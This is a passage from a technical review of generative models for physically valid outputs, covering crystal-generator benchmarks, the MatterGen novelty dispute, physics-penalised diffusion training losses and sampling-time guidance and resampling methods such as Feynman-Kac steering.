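A crystal that passes these checks may still have too much energy to last. Its *energy above the convex hull* is the difference in energy per atom between the crystal and the lowest-energy mixture of known materials that its atoms could form. Suppose the pure elements A and B have an energy of 0, a known compound AB has −1 electronvolt (eV) per atom, and a model generates A₃B with −0.45 eV per atom. The same atoms could form AB and leftover A, with half the atoms in each, averaging −0.5 eV per atom, so A₃B is 0.05 eV per atom above the hull.

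Betala and colleagues call a crystal stable if it is on or below the hull, and metastable if it is up to 0.1 eV per atom above it. A crystal's classification can change when someone finds a compound that lowers the hull. If A₂B were found to have a formation energy of −0.9 eV per atom, three quarters of the atoms in A₃B could form that compound, for an average of −0.675 eV per atom. The same generated crystal would then be 0.225 eV per atom above the hull and no longer count as metastable.

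The *S.U.N. rate* is the share of generated crystals that are stable, unique (not repeats of one another) and novel (absent from a reference database). The M.S.U.N. rate is the same measure for metastable crystals.

### Results for 12 crystal generators

Betala and colleagues tested 12 models trained on the same dataset. They evaluated 2,500 crystals from each model except CrystalFormer, for which they had 1,000. Their reference database, LeMat-Bulk, has about 5 million structures. To save time, they estimated energies with three *learned potentials*, neural networks trained to reproduce the results of quantum-mechanical calculations. They scored the crystals as submitted.

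The table also includes a sample of materials that chemists have made and two baselines that do not use generative AI. All figures are percentages of the submitted crystals.

| Source | Type | Valid | Novel | Stable | Metastable | S.U.N. | M.S.U.N. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatterGen | diffusion | 95.7 | 70.5 | 0.5 | 36.0 | 0.1 | 15.8 |
| DiffCSP | diffusion | 95.7 | 66.2 | 1.1 | 32.2 | 0.0 | 9.3 |
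| DiffCSP++ | diffusion | 95.3 | 62.0 | 0.7 | 27.6 | 0.2 | 5.3 |
| SymmCD | diffusion | 73.4 | 47.0 | 0.5 | 19.4 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| ADiT | flow matching | 90.6 | 26.0 | 0.1 | 37.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| PLaID++ | language model | 96.0 | 24.2 | 6.4 | 67.6 | 0.9 | 7.8 |
| LLaMat2-CIF | language model | 84.4 | 30.0 | 0.4 | 35.7 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| LLaMat3-CIF | language model | 15.4 | 10.5 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
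| WyFormer | other transformer | 93.4 | 66.4 | 0.2 | 16.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| WyFormer-DFT | other transformer | 95.2 | 66.4 | 1.5 | 27.6 | 0.3 | 8.3 |
| CrystalFormer | other transformer | 69.9 | 31.8 | 0.9 | 29.3 | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| Crystal-GFN | reward-trained generator | 51.7 | 51.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random decoration | baseline | 97.0 | 94.5 | 0.1 | 15.8 | 0.1 | 14.1 |
| Ion substitution | baseline | 99.2 | 1.4 | 7.5 | 78.9 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
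| Synthesised materials | real | 96.9 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 63.2 | 0.2 | 2.3 |

Most of the 12 models have learned the basic geometry. Seven exceed 90% validity, and the best are close to the 96.9% of the real materials. But fewer than 1% of each model's crystals were stable, unique and novel (S.U.N.). PLaID++ produced 22 such crystals out of 2,500, and MatterGen produced 2.

MatterGen, a diffusion model from Microsoft, generated the most novel crystals and had the highest M.S.U.N. rate of the 12 models. PLaID++ generated many more stable crystals, but only about a quarter of its output was novel. Betala and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between stability and novelty. The trade-off is only a tendency, because SymmCD did worse than MatterGen on novelty and no better on stability.

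The baselines, which don't use a generative model, show the same tradeoff between novelty and stability. Random decoration places elements at random into known crystal patterns, in combinations whose charges balance, and then uses a learned potential to discard the high-energy results. Almost all of its crystals were novel, but almost none were stable. Ion substitution replaces atoms in known stable compounds with similar atoms, and most of its crystals were metastable but already known.

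Betala and colleagues conclude that the best generative models handle the trade-off better than either baseline. However, MatterGen's M.S.U.N. rate was only slightly higher than random decoration's, at 15.8% against 14.1%, and the next best model's was 9.3%. With 2,500 crystals each, the gap between MatterGen and random decoration could be partly chance.

*CrystalREPA* (Zhang, Jin et al., 2026) traces the shortage of stable crystals to the training data, which consist mostly of stable or nearly stable crystals. The models are rarely trained on distorted, high-energy crystals and never learn how unfavourable they are. On average, training the generators to match the internal representations of learned potentials raised MatterGen's share of metastable crystals from 57% to 63% and lowered its share of novel ones from 65% to 62%. *Crystalite* (Hadži Veljković, Rosenthal et al., 2026) reports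 a higher S.U.N. rate for its newer diffusion model than for the models it was compared with, but also describes a trade-off between novelty, validity and stability.

### Why verdicts on crystals are less certain

Some real materials fail the charge neutrality test. In the magnetic mineral magnetite, Fe₃O₄, the iron atoms have an average charge of +8/3, so a check that assigns every iron atom the same whole-number charge would reject it. Metal alloys don't fit a scheme of fixed charges at all. SMACT, a widely used checker, accepts only about 83% of the materials in the LeMat-Bulk dataset. Betala and colleagues wrote a more flexible check that accepts 94%, but their full set of validity tests rejects about 3% of the synthesised materials.

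The stability labels are much less reliable. All of the synthesised materials exist, but only 2.2% counted as stable, and about a third were neither stable nor metastable. A crystal above the hull is therefore not physically impossible in the way two overlapping atoms are. The ion-substitution crystals had all been exactly on the hull in earlier quantum-mechanical calculations, but only 7.5% counted as stable here. A crystal on the hull fails the strict test if its estimated energy is even slightly too high, or if the larger database contains a more stable competitor.

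Some of the uncertainty comes from the learned potentials. Betala and colleagues compared the potentials' stability labels with those from quantum-mechanical calculations, using the F1 score, which is 1 when the labels agree completely. One potential, UMA, scored 0.67 when they compared its energies with a hull from quantum-mechanical calculations. The score rose to 0.83 when UMA also supplied the energies for the hull, because many of its errors cancelled out. Even then, if UMA mislabelled as many unstable structures as stable ones, about one in six of its "stable" labels would be wrong.

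Reported stability rates can depend as much on the test procedure as on the model, so they are comparable only within a single study. PLaID++'s share of stable crystals rose from 6.4% to 27.2% when the smaller training dataset replaced LeMat-Bulk as the reference. Relaxing ADiT's crystals to a lower energy before scoring raised its stable share from 0.1% to 17.6%. MatterGen's S.U.N. rate was 0.1% in this benchmark but 1.9% in the tests by Zhang, Jin and colleagues, who also used a version trained on the smaller dataset.

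Even a correct energy is not enough to tell whether a crystal can be made. Diamond has slightly more energy than graphite under everyday conditions, but it lasts because its atoms cannot easily rearrange. Conversely, there may be no practical way to make a stable crystal from available ingredients. Betala and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark does not measure how easily atoms can rearrange or whether synthesis is feasible.

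### The dispute over MatterGen's compound

Making a generated crystal is stronger evidence than an energy estimate, but chemists may still disagree about what they have made. When Zeni and colleagues at Microsoft introduced MatterGen in 2025, they synthesised one of its predictions, TaCr₂O₆, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen. Each metal has its own positions in the predicted crystal, but the two metals were mixed at random over the same positions in the sample, which chemists call *disorder*.

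Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argues that the compound was not new. In 1971, chemists had described a disordered crystal that has the same structure and contains equal amounts of tantalum and chromium. According to Juelsholt, the reference data that the MatterGen team used to check for novelty included this crystal, and the training data contained three ordered versions of it.

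Juelsholt also reanalysed the team's X-ray measurements. The team's fit had assumed that the atoms do not vibrate, which is impossible and affects the estimated composition. When the fit included realistic vibrations, tantalum made up about 43% of the metal atoms, which is closer to the 50% in the known compound than to the 33% MatterGen predicted. Juelsholt cautions that this estimate may also be inaccurate, because the details of the instrument are unknown.

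The disagreement is partly about definitions. Nobody had reported the exact composition that MatterGen predicted, and Juelsholt acknowledges that chemists disagree about whether a new mixing ratio in a known series counts as a new material. Automatic novelty checks handle such cases poorly. The benchmark of Betala and colleagues, for example, compares a generated crystal only with known crystals of the same composition, so it would not compare TaCr₂O₆ with the known compound TaCrO₄. Among MatterGen's other published predictions, the only previously reported compounds Juelsholt found were some iron oxides, which the MatterGen team had already identified as probable ordered versions of disordered materials.

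## Adding the physics to the training loss

The standard training loss of a diffusion model contains no physics, so the most direct remedy is to add the residual of the network's output to the loss as a penalty. This is a soft constraint, so violations remain possible. Sampling works as before and takes no longer.

### Treating a physical law as an observation

Bastek and colleagues derive such a loss for their physics-informed diffusion models (PIDM). They imagine an instrument that measures the residual R(x₀) of each sample with a Gaussian error of variance s², and that always reads zero. The log-probability of that reading is

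log q(0 | x₀) = −‖R(x₀)‖² / (2s²) + constant

Training maximises the likelihood of these *virtual observations* together with that of the real data. Raising the likelihood of a zero reading reduces the squared residual, and a smaller s² enforces the law more strictly.

Strictly, the residual should come from the model's own finished samples, but generating them at every training step would be too slow. Bastek and colleagues start from noised training data instead and calculate the residual on an estimate x₀* of the clean sample. The loss then has two terms:

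L = E [ λₜ ‖x₀ − x̂₀‖² + (c / 2vₜ) ‖R(x₀*)‖² ]

The first term is the usual denoising error, weighted by λₜ, which depends on the noise level. In the penalty, c sets the overall strength, and vₜ is the variance of the fresh noise that the original sampler adds at step t. This variance is largest at high noise, so the penalty is weakest where the estimate of the clean sample is least reliable. If the estimate for the four-cell channel contains 10.1 units of water instead of 10, the squared residual is 0.01, which adds 0.005 to the loss when vₜ/c is 1 and 0.5 when vₜ/c is 0.01.

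One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a clean sample x₀, a step t and some noise, and mix them into xₜ.
2. Run the network on xₜ to get the denoised estimate x̂₀.
3. Obtain x₀*, either by mean estimation or by sample estimation.
4. Calculate the residual R(x₀*), for example from differences between neighbouring pixels.
5. Add the two terms and adjust the network's weights to reduce the sum.

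*Mean estimation* uses x̂₀ itself as x₀*. *Sample estimation* jumps from xₜ to the lowest noise level in a single DDIM step and runs the network again there, which gives an estimate closer to a finished sample. Bastek and colleagues found no notable benefit from adding more steps in between.

The choice matters because of the Jensen gap. Bastek and colleagues prove that with an exact score and exact sampling, the penalty leaves the best solution unchanged, because every finished sample already has a residual of zero. The proof doesn't cover mean estimation, where the residual of a correct average may not be zero. Bien and colleagues calculate how far the penalty then moves the network's best prediction away from the true average m. If η is the weight of the penalty relative to the data term, and J is the matrix of derivatives of R, then for small η

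shift ≈ −η J(m)ᵀ R(m)

Suppose a noisy state is equally likely to have come from (1, 0) or (0, 1) on the unit circle. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), where the residual is −0.5 and J is (1, 1). With η = 0.1, the formula shifts each coordinate by 0.05. The prediction moves closer to the circle, but it is no longer the average that the sampler needs to follow the score.

### Results on fluid flow and mechanical structures

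For their main test, Bastek and colleagues trained on 10,000 Darcy-flow samples on a 64 × 64 grid. PIDM's generated samples had residuals about 100 times smaller than those of a standard diffusion model. Mean estimation gave lower residuals than sample estimation and was faster to train. On a single GPU, training took about 13 hours for the standard model, 16 hours with mean estimation (23% longer) and 22 hours with sample estimation (69% longer).

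Two earlier methods did much worse in the same test. CoCoGen, which corrects samples with residual gradients while generating them, reduced the residual moderately. A network that received the residual's gradient as an extra input showed no significant improvement. Bastek and colleagues suspect the network did not learn to use this input because its training loss did not penalize the residual.

Their second test was topology optimisation, in which an engineer looks for the stiffest structure that a limited amount of material allows. The model receives the loads, the supports and the permitted volume, and it generates the material layout and the way the structure bends. After training on 30,000 optimised structures, PIDM's median residual was 33% lower than the standard model's for familiar supports and loads, and 35% lower for unfamiliar ones. The average error in the amount of material also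 fell, from 2.9% to 2.3% in the familiar cases. The standard model's structures were slightly stiffer, but it missed the volume target by more, and extra material makes a structure stiffer.

The penalty must also match the numerical method that produced the data. When Bastek and colleagues calculated the structural residual from differences between pixels, even the training examples had non-zero residuals, because a different method had produced them. They switched to the original solver's equations so that the penalty would not push the model away from correct data.

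### Whether the penalty harms the data fit

The dispute is about penalties of reasonable strength, since one that is too strong certainly does harm. In the unit-circle test of Bastek and colleagues, a moderate c brought samples closer to the circle and kept them spread around it, but higher values increasingly concentrated them at one point.

Bastek and colleagues found that adding the physics to the loss did no lasting harm to denoising on Darcy flow. They measured the denoising error on 1,000 fields the model had not trained on. With sample estimation, this error at first fell much as it did for the standard model, and with mean estimation it eventually reached a similar level. Both versions were also less prone than the standard model to overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data. They suggest that the physical law helps the network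 learn how the data arise.

Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that adding the residual term clearly raised the diffusion loss on the Stokes problem, which describes a fluid beside an oscillating wall. On Darcy flow, their version of PIDM reduced the mean squared residual by only 22%, and the Fréchet distance between generated and real fields rose from 0.78 to 1.98. They attribute these results to the Jensen gap.

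However, their version of PIDM used mean estimation and the same penalty weight at every noise level, without the relaxing weight that Bastek and colleagues introduced to limit this conflict. They also used a different network and different Darcy data. The experiments show that a fixed penalty on the denoised estimate can do harm, but they don't refute the original result.

Bien and colleagues ran a better test because they kept the relaxing weight and tried a range of strengths. They used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to measure how far the generated fields were from real ones. Here, MMD compares features such as amplitude and steepest gradient. The table also includes their "anchored" version of the penalty. The Burgers equation describes waves that steepen into sharp fronts.

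| Equation | Training loss | Mean residual | MMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darcy | standard | 6.0 | 0.054 |
| Darcy | PIDM | 0.28 | 0.046 |
| Darcy | anchored | 0.35 | 0.028 |
| Burgers | standard | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Burgers | PIDM, smallest weights | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| Burgers | anchored | 0.23 | 0.037 |

The side effects of a physics penalty depend on both the equation and the penalty's weight. On Darcy flow, a small penalty cut the residual about 21-fold without harming the data fit, which supports Bastek and colleagues. A larger penalty flattened the pressure fields and raised the MMD to 0.20. On the Burgers equation, PIDM harmed the fit at every weight tested. At high weights its residuals were very low, but only because the generated waves had become weak and smooth.

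### Why a penalty favours some valid states

Bien and colleagues trace the harm to differences in how sensitive the residual is. In the Burgers equation, an error in the wave's height changes the residual most where the wave is steep. A network that always makes some error can therefore reduce its penalty by predicting smoother waves. If x₀ is the true sample, y is another valid state and δ is a typical error, predictions around y have the lower total loss when

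η E[ ‖R(x₀ + δ)‖² − ‖R(y + δ)‖² ] > ‖y − x₀‖²

For example, suppose the average squared residual is 4 around the true wave and 1 around a smoother one, and the squared distance between the two waves is 2. Predicting the smoother wave instead of the true one lowers the residual term by 3η but adds 2 to the squared error, so it gives a lower total loss once η exceeds two thirds.

The favoured state need not occur in the data. In one test, the data lay on a circle in ten-dimensional space, but the constraint held on the whole surrounding sphere. As the penalty grew, the samples moved off the plane of the circle to points where the residual was still zero.

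The same thing may happen in chemistry. In a reaction, molecules pass through a *transition state*, the highest-energy point on the easiest route from the starting materials to the products. The forces on the atoms are zero there, but they are also zero in a stable molecule. Bien and colleagues trained a flow-matching model to generate transition states and then added a penalty on the forces. The share of structures with the right kind of energy peak fell from 57% to 36%. The median of the largest force in each structure doubled, even though the penalty acted on the forces directly.

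Their anchored penalty replaces R(x̂₀) with J(x₀)(x̂₀ − x₀), scaled by the size of J. It measures how much a prediction error would change the physics residual near the true sample, so moving towards another valid state can never reduce it. With this penalty, the share of correct transition states rose to 60%. However, the method needs extra derivatives at every training step and can still shift the average prediction, and large penalty weights still smooth the Burgers fronts.

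### Splitting a constraint into simpler parts

The algebraic form of a law also affects how safe it is to penalise violations. Zhou, Wang and Yu (2024), in *Generating Physical Dynamics under Priors*, sort constraints by form and build a different penalty for each. For linear constraints, such as the total momentum of several bodies, they apply the penalty directly to the denoised estimate, because these constraints have no Jensen gap.

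If a constraint multiplies two unknown quantities, Zhou and colleagues take one of them from the clean training sample. Suppose permeability K times pressure gradient g must equal 2, and a noisy state is equally likely to have come from K = 1, g = 2 or from K = 2, g = 1. K and g both average 1.5, and the product of those averages is 2.25, which violates the constraint. When K is taken from the clean sample, the residual Kg − 2 is linear in the network's prediction of g.

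This reduces the conflict but does not remove it. In the example, the penalty alone is smallest at g = 1.2 rather than at the average, 1.5, because an error in g counts four times as much when K is 2. Zhou and colleagues prove that, in general, the penalty's optimum is a reweighted average.

More complicated laws can be broken into pieces. For example, the energy of three bodies moving under gravity depends on their squared speeds and the inverse distances between them, so the penalty compares these quantities with their values in the training sample, without calculating the total energy. This penalty reduced the energy error of generated motions from 4.33 to 0.55. Penalising the energy of the denoised estimate directly could make the results worse than using no penalty.

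In another test, with five bodies joined by springs, a penalty on momentum cut the momentum error from 5.37 to 0.39. The gains on fluid and wave equations were much smaller. The error in satisfying the equations fell by 3% to 4% for advection (a pattern carried along by a flow), Burgers and shallow-water samples.

### Penalising the finished sample

Zhang and colleagues avoid penalising an average by splitting the training into two stages. Their method is called physics-informed distillation of diffusion models (PIDDM). They first train an ordinary flow-matching model, the *teacher*, with no physics in its loss. The teacher then turns random noise ε into samples x₀ in 100 deterministic steps. A second network d, the *student*, learns to make the same journey in one step, with the loss

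L = E [ ‖d(ε) − x₀‖² + λ ‖R(d(ε))‖² ]

The teacher always turns the same noise into the same sample, so the student has a single target for each input and doesn't have to average over several. The student's output is also the finished sample, so the penalty acts directly on what the user receives. An optional refinement adjusts the starting noise by gradient descent to lower the residual further.

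The table shows the results on Darcy flow. The residual is a mean square in units of 10⁻⁴.

| Model | Residual | Fréchet distance | Network evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1.585 | 0.782 | 100 |
| PIDM, version of Zhang and colleagues | 1.236 | 1.983 | 100 |
| Student without penalty | 1.642 | 0.825 | 1 |
| Student with penalty | 0.226 | 0.754 | 1 |
| Student with penalty and refinement | 0.148 | 0.385 | 80 |

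The student had one-seventh of the teacher's residual and generated a sample in 4 milliseconds, or in 1.2 seconds with refinement. A student trained without the penalty was just as fast, but its residual was slightly higher than the teacher's, so the first student's physical improvement came from the penalty. Zhang and colleagues found that removing the penalty also raised the residual, roughly tenfold, with three other ways of training a one-step student.

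The results for data fit are more mixed. Without refinement, the student reproduced the mean and spread of the Darcy fields slightly less accurately than its teacher, although its Fréchet distance was a little lower. The comparison with PIDM is also less reliable for other equations. Three of PIDM's four quality figures are identical for the Poisson and Burgers equations, even though the residuals are in different units, so one set was probably copied by mistake.

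A student also learns the teacher's errors. Bien and colleagues point out that the penalty can still favour less sensitive states unless the student is perfect.

Baldan and colleagues calculate the residual on a sample closer to the finished one, within a single training stage. Their flow-matching method first runs several sampling steps from the noisy state to the end, which takes more memory. It calculates separate gradients for the data loss and the physics loss and combines them into a direction that reduces both, so it needs no fixed balance between the two. If the gradients are (1, 0) for the data and (−0.6, 0.8) for the physics, a step against the physics gradient alone would raise the data loss. A small step against the combined direction, about (0.45, 0.89), lowers both losses equally. If the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, no such step exists.

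### Adapting the weight to the residuals

*PILD* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the virtual observations of PIDM but replaces their Gaussian error with a Laplace distribution. The penalty then grows with the absolute residual instead of its square, so a few extreme values have less influence. *PILD* also uses sample estimation.

Their adaptive weight corrects a second averaging problem. The likelihood of a zero reading should be averaged over all the clean samples compatible with xₜ before taking the logarithm. If S is the size of the residual, with mean μ and variance τ² over those samples, and b is the scale of the Laplace distribution, then

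−log E[exp(−S/b)] ≈ μ/b − τ²/(2b²)

A simple penalty of μ/b leaves out the second term and is therefore too strong when the residuals vary a lot. Zeng and colleagues compensate by replacing b with

b + τ²/(2μ)

If b is 1 and the residuals have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, the scale doubles and the penalty halves. If the standard deviation is 0.2 instead, the scale rises by 1%. In practice, the program estimates μ and τ² from recent training batches. These contain many noisy states, so the estimated variance also includes differences between unrelated samples.

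In a test on turbulent plasma, PILD predicted the electron density with an error of 0.074, compared with 0.107 for PIDM. For the forces on a racing car's tyres, its errors were 3% to 10% lower than PIDM's. The gain on plasma came from several changes. A model without physics had an error of 0.122, which fell to 0.102 with a squared penalty and 0.088 with an absolute one. Adding the adaptive weight reduced it to 0.081, and adding a term that ties the network's internal state to the measurements reduced it to 0.074.

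These figures measure accuracy rather than physical validity, and each comes from a single trained model. On Darcy flow, PILD also had a lower residual than PIDM, and the two had similar data losses. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their method only reduces the Jensen gap.

### Hydrostatic balance in a weather model

A physics penalty can improve forecasts even when it worsens the ordinary training score. Subramaniam, Durran and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Imposing the Fundamental Dynamical Constraint of Hydrostatic Balance*, using a global weather model that is not a diffusion model. The model is trained to predict the next state by minimising squared error, and it builds long forecasts step by step.

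They first tried a hard constraint. The model predicted the heights of the pressure levels and the temperature at the lowest one, and a formula based on hydrostatic balance gave the temperatures above it. This failed, partly because errors accumulated with height. The formula fixes the average temperature of each layer, so if the bottom of a layer is 0.5 K too warm, the top comes out 0.5 K too cold. Each layer also adds its own errors.

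Subramaniam and colleagues then fine-tuned the trained model with a soft penalty. The ERA5 training data are themselves slightly out of balance on the model's coarse levels, so the penalty tolerates small residuals. For a residual r and a tolerance α, it is

f(r) = (r/α)² / (1 + exp(1 − (r/α)²))

Well below the tolerance, this penalty is about a quarter of an ordinary squared penalty, and well above the tolerance the two are almost equal. The strictest of the three versions tested had a tolerance of 0.21 K in the lowest layer.

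The penalty increased the single-step error in the heights of the 500 and 250 hPa surfaces. But in twice-weekly forecasts for 2017 and 2018, height errors were substantially lower from about day 7. At 850 hPa, the height error reached 60 metres about a day later than in the original model. Wind forecasts improved less at that level, and temperature and humidity forecasts hardly changed. The extra training involved in fine-tuning is unlikely to explain the gain on its own, because the forecasts generally improved as the penalty became stricter.

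In the two lowest layers, the imbalance fell from about 0.7 K to less than 0.05 K over the first few days of the forecast, which is below the roughly 0.2 K in ERA5 at full vertical resolution. This doesn't necessarily mean that the forecasts have lost real atmospheric behaviour, because ERA5 itself comes from a model that assumes hydrostatic balance, and its calculated imbalance depends on how many vertical levels the calculation uses.

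The result also matters for the dispute over PIDM, where both sides rely partly on the denoising loss. A rise in this average single-step error does not by itself show that the final output is worse.

### What a training loss cannot do

No penalty in a training loss can guarantee that a particular output obeys the law. The loss is an average, so it can hide rare failures. If 999 of 1,000 samples have a residual of zero and one has a residual of 1, the mean squared residual is the same as if every sample had a residual of about 0.03. The sampler never calculates the residual, so it returns bad samples along with good ones. Bien and colleagues found that even their anchored models had larger residuals than the data, and suggest correcting the finished samples by projection.

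The trained network also reflects only the constraints in its loss. It can accept new values for its existing inputs, as the topology model did with unfamiliar loads and supports. But if an engineer later needs to limit the pressure at one point of a Darcy flow, the model has no input for that rule and needs retraining. Retraining can start from the existing model. *Physics-Constrained Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Models for Generation and Inverse Problems* (2025) adds constraints to an already trained flow-matching model in a second training stage. *PMosFM* (2026) describes training-time methods as moving the physics calculations offline. This saves time when one law applies to many samples.

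## Steering the sampler with gradients and resampling

An engineer who needs to add a rule after training can change the sampler without retraining the network. *Guidance* adds a gradient term at each sampling step that pushes the sample towards satisfying the rule. Resampling runs several candidates in parallel and copies the promising ones. Both methods approximate a correction to the score that has an exact formula but takes too much computation to evaluate.

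### The exact constrained score

Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe derive the formula by asking what the noisy data would look like if every clean sample were feasible. Let C be the feasible set. The density of a noisy state xₜ would then be

pₜᶜ(xₜ) ∝ ∫_C p(xₜ | x₀) p(x₀) dx₀

By Bayes' theorem, p(xₜ | x₀) p(x₀) equals p(x₀ | xₜ) pₜ(xₜ). The factor pₜ(xₜ) does not depend on x₀, so it comes out of the integral, and what remains is the probability that the finished sample will be feasible. Taking the logarithm and then the gradient gives the constrained score:

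∇ log pₜᶜ(xₜ) = ∇ log pₜ(xₜ) + ∇ log P(x₀ ∈ C | xₜ)

The first term is the ordinary score. The second points in the direction in which a feasible result becomes more likely.

Suppose only +1 is allowed in the earlier example with two training points, −1 and +1. With noise of variance t, the ordinary score at x is (tanh(x/t) − x)/t. The probability that x came from +1 is P = 1/(1 + exp(−2x/t)), so the formula's second term is 2(1 − P)/t. Their sum is (1 − x)/t, which is exactly the score of a dataset containing only +1. At t = 0.01 and x = −0.1, the ordinary score is −90, which pulls the sample towards −1. The second term is +200, so the total is +110, which pulls the sample towards +1 instead.

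Nobody can calculate P for a real model, because the network outputs only the average of the clean samples compatible with a noisy state, and P depends on how those samples are spread. A program could estimate P by completing the sampling from each noisy state many times and counting the feasible results. With 200 sampling steps and 100 trial completions at each, one sample would take about 2 million network evaluations instead of 200. This method would fail for an exact equality constraint, because the feasible set has no volume and practically none of the completions would land in it.

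### Diffusion posterior sampling

Chung and colleagues introduced *diffusion posterior sampling* in 2023 for problems such as restoring a blurred photograph, where the user has a noisy measurement of the thing to be generated. It replaces the whole spread of clean samples with a single one, the denoised estimate x̂₀. To apply it to a constraint, the developer treats the constraint as an instrument that should read zero with a typical error s, like the virtual observations of Bastek and colleagues. If R is the residual, the missing term becomes

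∇ log P(x₀ ∈ C | xₜ) ≈ −(1/2s²) ∇ ‖R(x̂₀(xₜ))‖²

One guided step then goes as follows:

1. Run the network on xₜ to get the denoised estimate x̂₀.
2. Calculate the squared residual of x̂₀.
3. Differentiate backwards through the residual and the network to find how each number in xₜ affects it.
4. Take an ordinary sampling step to xₜ₋₁.
5. Subtract the gradient from step 3, multiplied by a guidance weight w.

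The backward pass in step 3 takes extra time and requires keeping the network's intermediate values in memory, but it makes the correction move related quantities together. The derivative of x̂₀ with respect to xₜ is αₜ/σₜ² times the covariance of the clean samples compatible with xₜ, so a correction to one quantity also changes those that vary with it in the data.

Because x̂₀ is an average, the approximation has a Jensen gap. In the two-point example, with s = 0.1, the approximate term at x = −0.1 is less than 0.0002, while the exact term is 200. The denoised estimate there is almost exactly −1 and barely changes with x, so its gradient does almost nothing to reverse the sampler's direction.

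### The guidance weight

Suppose the denoised estimate for the four-cell channel contains 10.4 units of water instead of 10, and assume that the estimate shifts by the same amount as the state. The gradient of the squared residual is 0.8 in every cell. A weight of 0.01 lowers the total only to 10.37, and a weight of 0.125 brings it to exactly 10. With a weight above 0.25, each correction overshoots by more than the error it was meant to correct.

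There is no such formula for the best weight with real constraints. If the weight is too small, the finished sample still violates the constraint. If it is too large, it pushes the state into regions where noisy data never occur. The network was not trained on such states, so its next estimate is unreliable, and the final sample may not resemble the data. A fixed weight must also work at every noise level, including high noise, where the Jensen gap makes the residual misleading.

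In principle, the tolerance s determines the weight w = h/(2s²), where h is the sampling step size. If h is 0.002 and s is 0.1, w is 0.1 and one correction removes 80% of the channel's surplus. Tightening s to 0.01 raises w to 10, and one correction then turns a surplus of 0.4 units into a deficit of 31.6. An exact constraint requires s = 0, which makes the weight infinite. Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe point out that the gradient becomes unstable in this limit and is informative only right next to the feasible set. Developers therefore usually choose a moderate weight by trial and error, which makes the constraint soft.

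### DiffusionPDE and CoCoGen

DiffusionPDE, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses this kind of guidance to reconstruct a physical field from a few measurements. Each step subtracts two gradients, one to reduce the mismatch between the denoised estimate and the measurements, and the other to reduce the residual of the governing equation. The developer has to balance the weights of the two gradients.

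CoCoGen, by Jacobsen, Zhuang and Duraisamy, is simpler. Osaka, Takeishi and Yairi (2026), in *Self-Augmented Diffusion Guidance for Physics-Informed Generation*, write its update as

xₜ₋₁ = Step(xₜ) − γ ∇‖R(xₜ)‖²

where Step is the ordinary sampling step and γ is the weight. The residual comes from the current state instead of the denoised estimate, so the program does not need to differentiate through the network. But noise inflates the residual of the current state, so the correction means most near the end of sampling.

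Developers can also combine CoCoGen with a physics penalty in the training loss. Osaka and colleagues tried this on short sequences of a swirling two-dimensional flow and got a mean residual of 0.0069, compared with 0.0497 for a standard diffusion model. That comparison does not separate the contributions of the two methods.

### Feynman-Kac steering

A gradient exists only if the check is differentiable, and many checks are programs that simply return a score. Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, avoid gradients by selecting among candidates during sampling. They call the method *Feynman-Kac steering*. For a physical constraint, the score is an energy E that grows with the violation, and the target distribution is

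p_target(x₀) ∝ p(x₀) exp(−λE(x₀))

Here λ sets the strictness. If E is zero for every valid sample, valid samples keep their relative probabilities, and an invalid one with λE = 2 becomes about seven times rarer. As λ grows, the target approaches the constrained distribution.

The sampler works like this:

1. Start k candidates from independent noise.
2. Advance each candidate by one or more ordinary sampling steps.
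3. Calculate the energy of each candidate's denoised estimate.
4. Give each candidate a weight, which is larger if its energy is low or has fallen.
5. Draw k new candidates at random from the old ones in proportion to their weights.
6. Repeat from step 2 until no noise remains.

Suppose four candidates have energies of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and λ is 1. Their first weights are exp(−E), or 1, 0.37, 0.14 and 0.05. On average, the next four candidates include 2.6 copies of the first and about one of the second, and they rarely include either of the others. The copies then diverge because the sampler adds fresh noise to each.

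Repeated resampling must not penalize the same violation twice. One solution is to weight each candidate by exp(λ(E_before − E_now)), which depends only on the change in energy since the last resampling. For example, with λ = 1 and E_before initially set to 0, a candidate whose energy goes from 3 to 1 to 0 gets weights of exp(−3), exp(2) and exp(1). These multiply to 1, the correct weight for a finished sample with no violation. Because the intermediate energies cancel, errors in the denoised estimates make the search less efficient but do not change the target distribution. As the number of candidates grows, the samples converge to that distribution, a guarantee that diffusion posterior sampling lacks.

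The guarantee provides little assurance with only three or four candidates. If none of them is heading for a valid sample, resampling only copies the least bad one. Resampling also reduces variety, because several finished samples may descend from the same candidate. Singhal and colleagues found that weights based on the best score so far could leave less variety than weights based on changes in the score.

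In their tests on an image generator, a model scored images by predicting which ones people would prefer. An ordinary sample scored 0.19 and took 2.4 seconds. Gradient guidance raised the score to 0.67 in 20 seconds, while steering four candidates raised it to 0.90 in 8.1 seconds. Generating four independent images and keeping the best scored 0.74, so selecting during sampling helped beyond the benefit of extra attempts. Combining gradients and resampling scored highest, at 1.29, but took 55 seconds. *Feynman-Kac-Flow* (2025) adapts the method to flow matching.

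### Physics potentials in Boltz-1x and Boltz-2x

Boltz-1 sometimes placed entire molecular chains on top of one another. *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* adds *Boltz-steering*, which combines Feynman-Kac steering with gradient guidance and is used in a version of the model called Boltz-1x. In *Boltz-2*, Passaro, Corso and colleagues (2025) apply the same method to the newer model to get Boltz-2x.

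The energy adds up penalties for clashes, overlapping chains, wrong handedness, bent double bonds and other errors. Each penalty is zero throughout an allowed range. For example, a distance d between bonded atoms with expected limits L and U contributes

max(d − 1.2U, 0) + max(0.8L − d, 0)

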